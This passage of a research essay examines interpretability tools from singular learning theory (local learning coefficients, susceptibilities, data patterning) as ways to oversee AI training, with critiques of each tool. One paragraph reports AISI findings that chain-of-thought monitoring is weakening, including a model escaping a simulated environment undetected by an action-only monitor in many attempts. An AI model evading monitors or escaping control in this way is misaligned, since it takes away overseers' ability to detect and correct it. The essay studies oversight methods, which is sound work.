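Elliott and colleagues defined each phase in advance as a set of policies, and a program labeled the agent as being in a phase when its action probabilities came close enough to that set. They then compared the LLC estimates with these labels. Hoogland and colleagues had instead used the LLC to find the stages first. Nobody had to find a transition in the gridworld from the LLC alone, so the results do not show how often such a search would miss a real change or detect one that had not happened.

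The labels depend on the cutoff for "close enough", which was 15% of the largest possible distance from the set. Above 16%, the program detected phase 2 too early because the cutoff was larger than the distance between the first two phases. Tightening the cutoff to 8.5% lengthened the measured gap between those phases by 43%. The timing of the last transition was less sensitive to the cutoff.

The list of phases is also slightly incomplete. The November appendix describes another, infrequent phase in which, for example, the mouse acts correctly whenever the cheese is not to its right. If a few runs can produce an extra policy in a grid of 121 cells, a list drawn up in advance for a large model would probably miss many policies.

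A jump in the LLC also does not identify the new goal. The same rise from 126 to 329 could accompany a new skill, a new goal or a more elaborate way of pursuing the old goal. A researcher still has to study the agent's behavior or internal workings to find out which. Doing so is easy for the mouse, because the researcher can draw its entire policy for any cheese position as a grid of arrows.

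## From detecting a change to overseeing training

Nobody can draw the policy of a large language model as a grid of arrows. To act on a jump in its LLC, an overseer would have to find which part of the network changed, which training data the change depends on, and how to alter the data to get a different result. Researchers at Timaeus have proposed a tool for each step. They developed these tools mainly on the small language model in which Hoogland and colleagues found five stages, a two-layer transformer with about 3 million parameters.

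### Locating the change

An ordinary LLC estimate lets all the weights vary. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) let only the weights of one attention head vary and held the rest fixed. This gives a weight-refined LLC, which measures how much information that head holds. They could also calculate the loss on a different kind of data, such as computer code, which gives a data-refined LLC.

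The refined LLCs of the model's 16 heads followed similar curves early in training and then diverged. The researchers had an algorithm group the heads by the shape of their curves. The groups matched the heads' roles, which the researchers had worked out separately from what each head attended to and what went wrong when they switched it off. In the second layer, heads with high refined LLCs tended to have memorized many common token sequences, while heads with low ones followed simple rules, such as continuing a repeated pattern or closing a bracket.

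The data-refined version also led to a successful prediction. Two induction heads finished training with nearly identical LLCs on general text, but one had a clearly higher LLC on code, so Wang and colleagues predicted that it specialized in patterns common in code. They then looked for the passages where switching off each head hurt the model's predictions most, and that head's passages contained more punctuation and special characters. Refined LLCs also led them to a previously unknown circuit for predicting longer token sequences, which they corroborated with other methods.

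The tool can point researchers to structure they did not know about, at least in a model with 16 attention heads. They still have to read examples and switch off heads to learn what a head does. The tool also works best when a function sits in one part of the network, but a goal might be spread over many.

### Tracing the change to data

A material's magnetic susceptibility is how strongly its magnetization responds to a weak magnetic field. In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) defined a similar quantity for neural networks. The weak field corresponds to a small change in the training data, such as slightly more legal text, and the response is roughly the change in a head's refined LLC.

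For a single token in its context, the susceptibility of a head is

χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − *L*)

where φ is the rise in overall loss when only that head's weights vary, ℓ is the loss on the token and *L* is the average loss. The covariance is positive if the two quantities tend to rise together. Thanks to this formula, nobody has to retrain the model on the altered data. The random walk that researchers already use to estimate the LLC supplies all the numbers.

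Suppose the walk visits two settings of a head's weights equally often. The first is the trained setting. At the second, the overall loss is 0.2 higher and the loss on a repeated surname is 1.2 higher, which is 1.0 more than the average rise. The covariance is 0.05, so the susceptibility is −0.05. Disturbing the head makes the surname harder to predict, which suggests that the head normally helps to predict it. If the loss on the surname had fallen by 0.8 instead, the susceptibility would be +0.05, and the head would seem to be holding that prediction back. (Baker and colleagues interpret the signs after subtracting each head's average over all tokens.)

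They calculated susceptibilities for every head on a large sample of tokens and used principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the main patterns of variation in a table of numbers. The largest pattern concerned where words begin and end, and accounted for 95% of the variance in the first layer and 99% in the second. The next separated the heads of the induction circuit from all the others, and did so in all four models they trained from different seeds.

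The analysis found the circuit without anyone labeling the heads. But the researchers already knew it existed, and the pattern that revealed it accounted for only 1.8% of the variance in one layer and 0.4% in the other. In an unfamiliar model, it would be hard to tell which small patterns matter.

In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) moved to Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters. They calculated 780,000 sets of susceptibilities and found that the model responded to hundreds of distinct patterns, from basic syntax to the conventions of particular fields. Wang and Murfet (2026) report in *Patterning* that half of the clusters match features that sparse autoencoders, a more established interpretability tool, had found in a larger Pythia model. This match is useful evidence that susceptibilities pick up real structure.

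### Choosing data to change the model

If susceptibilities predict how a change in the data affects a model's structure, researchers can also start from the structure they want and solve for the data. Wang and Murfet call this patterning. Let d*h* be a list of small changes to the weight of each training example, and dμ the resulting changes in structure. Then

dμ = χ d*h*, and so d*h* = χ⁺ dμ

where χ is now the table of susceptibilities and χ⁺ is its pseudoinverse, which picks out the smallest change in the data that has the desired effect. A structure that responds only weakly to the data requires a large change. If it does not respond at all, no reweighting will help.

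Wang and Murfet first tried this on the induction circuit. They multiplied the training weight of the tokens most closely tied to the circuit by 0, 1, 2 or 4, and trained four models at each weight. With a weight of 0, induction heads hardly formed. With 2 or 4, they formed earlier and were stronger. Models with a weight of 1 typically had one induction head, while those with a weight of 4 often had three. Setting the weight to 0 had the side effect of changing how the model responded to numbers and parts of words, and all the reweighted models did worse on ordinary text than those with a weight of 1.

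This confirms the prediction, but it isn't a hard test, because one would expect a model to learn less about repeated sequences if they no longer count in training.

In their other experiment, which is closer to the alignment problem, a model must decide whether a string of brackets is properly nested. The training data leave out strings like "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order, so a model can get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by counting brackets. This is like training the mouse with the cheese always in the corner. Testing a model on the omitted strings shows which rule it has learned.

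Both rules reach zero loss, so according to the free energy formula, the one with the lower LLC should win. Wang and Murfet selected three transformers that checked nesting and three that counted from those Li and colleagues had already trained on this task. For each of 1,024 training strings, they measured how much the LLC of each solution would rise if the string were given extra weight. Strings that were properly nested except for two extra closing brackets raised the LLC of the nesting solution in particular. Strings with almost equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, but too many closing brackets early on, particularly raised the LLC of the counting solution.

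They then generated more strings of each kind and trained 100 new models on each altered data set. Models trained on the original data averaged 31% accuracy on the omitted strings, since most of them had learned to count. Accuracy fell to 0.4% with more almost-nested strings, where all 100 models counted, and rose to 49.7% with more almost-equal strings.

The almost-equal strings were supposed to raise the LLC of the counting solution, but they produced the second result by lowering the LLC of both solutions, with a much larger drop for nesting. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data may have been too large for a method that assumes tiny changes. They had removed 67,100 of the 100,000 original negative examples to make room for the new strings, compared with 36,600 for the other data set. This larger change had less effect, perhaps because almost-equal strings were already common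 in the original data.

None of the altered data sets contained a string on which the two rules give different answers, yet the choice of data changed which rule the models learned. This would be valuable to a developer who cannot create situations in which the intended goal and the wrong one lead to different behavior. But Wang and Murfet used the omitted strings to identify which rule each existing model followed. A developer who had such strings could simply add them to the training data. Without them, the developer would need some other way to obtain and recognize a model with each goal. The method was also much better at producing the wrong rule than the right one.

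The amount of computation required is another obstacle. Measuring enough susceptibilities for the induction experiment took about 500 times as much computation as training the model. Wang and Murfet expect this ratio to improve in larger models, because the computation needed for training grows faster with model size than the computation needed to measure one checkpoint. They also suggest training a second model to predict susceptibilities. They describe the applications to alignment as possible future uses.

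### Carrying the tools over to agents

Elliott and colleagues propose using these methods in reinforcement learning. Refined LLCs for single layers might reveal changes inside an agent that do not yet appear in its policy. To measure susceptibilities, researchers would vary the reward or the starting situations rather than the text. In the gridworld, for instance, they could measure how each layer responds when the cheese is in the corner slightly less often. Designers would then use patterning to choose starting situations that favor the policy they want.

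*Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities*, by Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, begins to apply the second of these tools to agents. The November 2026 version of the stagewise paper still lists reinforcement learning of language models as future work. The amount of computation needed will be a problem there too. Even one whole-network LLC estimate for the mouse took as many episodes as thousands of training steps, and refined estimates need a separate random walk for each part of the network.

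Reports that another way of monitoring AI models is weakening make a signal from the weights more attractive. Developers often have one AI model monitor another by reading its actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that several properties this monitoring relies on are weakening, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) and the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives some of the figures in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes; for earlier models the limit was about 6 minutes. Researchers also asked models to break out of a weakly protected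 simulated environment while a monitor watched only their actions. Claude Mythos 5.2, tested with its safeguards off, refused in 64% of the runs, but 45% of its attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) expect written reasoning to become less useful for monitoring as models grow more capable. An LLC estimate does not depend on what a model writes about its reasoning. This is a reason to want such tools, but it does not show that they work on these models, and Urdshals and co-authors do not make this argument.

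### Does the measurement survive at scale?

The compression study by Urdshals and colleagues, which AISI funded, is the main evidence that LLC estimates mean something in larger models. If a model has *d* weights and its loss may rise by ε, the theory predicts how precisely the weights must be stored. For small ε,

bits per weight ≈ (λ/*d*) · log₂(1/ε)

Suppose ε is 1/1,024 in the earlier example with two parameters. If both parameters matter, λ is 1 and each needs about 5 bits. If one is redundant, λ is 1/2 and the average is 2.5 bits per parameter.

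Urdshals and colleagues rounded the weights to fewer possible values and allowed the loss to rise by at most 0.5. They used checkpoints between steps 2,000 and 90,000, and also tried other ways of compressing or disturbing the weights.

| Method | How closely the result followed the LLC |
|---|---|
| Rounding, with the range of values chosen to keep the loss low | Close to a straight line over much of training (*R*² of at least 0.98) |
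| Rounding, with the range set by the largest weight | Same direction, but less close to a straight line |
| Replacing weight matrices with products of smaller ones | Mostly as expected, but flat late in training for the 6.9-billion-parameter model |
| Adding noise in proportion to each weight | Mostly as expected |
| Adding equal noise to every weight | No simple relation |
| Removing attention heads at random, then retraining | Too irregular to compare |

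The straight-line fits leave out some checkpoints. A simpler explanation for part of the correlation is that, in most of these models, both the LLC and the precision the model needs rise throughout training. When Urdshals and colleagues plotted precision against the training step instead of the LLC, the curves looked much the same. The study therefore shows that the two quantities rise together, but not that the LLC predicts compressibility better than the length of training does.

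The LLC values themselves are not credible. The estimates were in the hundreds, even for models with billions of weights. If a model with 6.9 billion weights had an LLC of 500, the formula would give less than a ten-millionth of a bit per weight at the study's loss limit, but rounding needs at least one bit per weight. The estimates also depend on how strongly the random walk avoids loss, and the setting that theory recommends is too low to give stable results. For these reasons, Urdshals and colleagues compare only checkpoints of the same model, measured with the same settings. The computing time is manageable, since one estimate for the largest model took about 3.5 hours on a single high-end graphics processor.

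These results support using the LLC as a rough measure of complexity in models about 2,000 times larger than the one with 3 million parameters. They don't show that the LLC can detect goals, since two agents with different goals could need equally complex networks. The study also covers only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Urdshals and colleagues say their framework does not yet explain what models gain from fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, which developers use to turn a text predictor into an agent.

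### Gradual changes, and too many of them

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of alignment, reviewed the 2023 agenda in a comment under *Towards Developmental Interpretability*. She called it one of the most interesting in the field and described her reservations as minor. One was that the agenda centers on phase transitions. She would put more emphasis on explaining how networks generalize, which SLT might do whether or not there are transitions. She also thought SLT lacked a link from ideal Bayesian learning to SGD and an account of what makes neural networks special among models with redundant parameters.

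The newer tools partly address her first point, because researchers can estimate refined LLCs and susceptibilities at any checkpoint, whether or not a transition is nearby, but both pieces are still missing.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, commented that the agenda understated the case for studying transitions. He argued that a model changes slowly enough between transitions for people to predict how its behavior will change. In his view, transitions matter most for safety because those predictions fail there.

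If he is right, it matters less that some changes are gradual. But people can catch a slow change early only if they are measuring the right thing. The regression transformer, for instance, slowly got worse on unusually large inputs, and its average performance would not have shown this.

The Pythia results make the worry about gradual change more serious. In all but the smallest of these models, the LLC rose smoothly, without the plateaus that marked the stages in the small transformers. Perhaps the checkpoints were too far apart to show steps, or many small transitions in different parts of the network added up to a smooth curve. Refined LLCs might distinguish these possibilities. Either way, an overseer who waited for a jump in the whole model's LLC might never see one.

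There may also be too many changes to inspect. *Towards Developmental Interpretability* cites evidence that learning is often confined to a small part of the space of possible weights, which would make each change easier to study but would not reduce the number of changes. If Pythia-14M responds to hundreds of patterns, a frontier model presumably responds to far more, and someone has to decide which are dangerous. Wang and Murfet suggest stating the unwanted structure in advance, for example by requiring that "no component should respond to deception patterns in the data". That would narrow the search only if researchers can first collect data that capture deception.

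### Could the theory speed up capabilities?

Another commenter on the agenda, Mikhail Samin, asked whether its proponents expected to find the conditions for a transition before it happened, and whether doing so would help advance AI capabilities. Murfet answered only the first question. He said that in the small models studied so far, the learning coefficient seemed to give an earlier sign of a transition underway than training or test performance did, but he did not know whether it could detect a new structure just as it starts to form.

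The concern is reasonable, because reversing the sign of the reweighting that suppressed the induction circuit made the circuit form sooner, and that circuit gives a model a useful ability. Urdshals and colleagues note that halving the memory a model needs could double its operational value. They also see a use in security, because knowing how far a model can be compressed would help establish how much data a thief would have to copy to steal a dangerous capability.

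For now, patterning is a poor way to build better models, because it takes far more compute than ordinary training and the reweighted language models were worse at predicting ordinary text. But overseers also need it to become more efficient, and any method efficient enough to steer a frontier model away from a dangerous structure could probably be used to steer it toward a profitable one.
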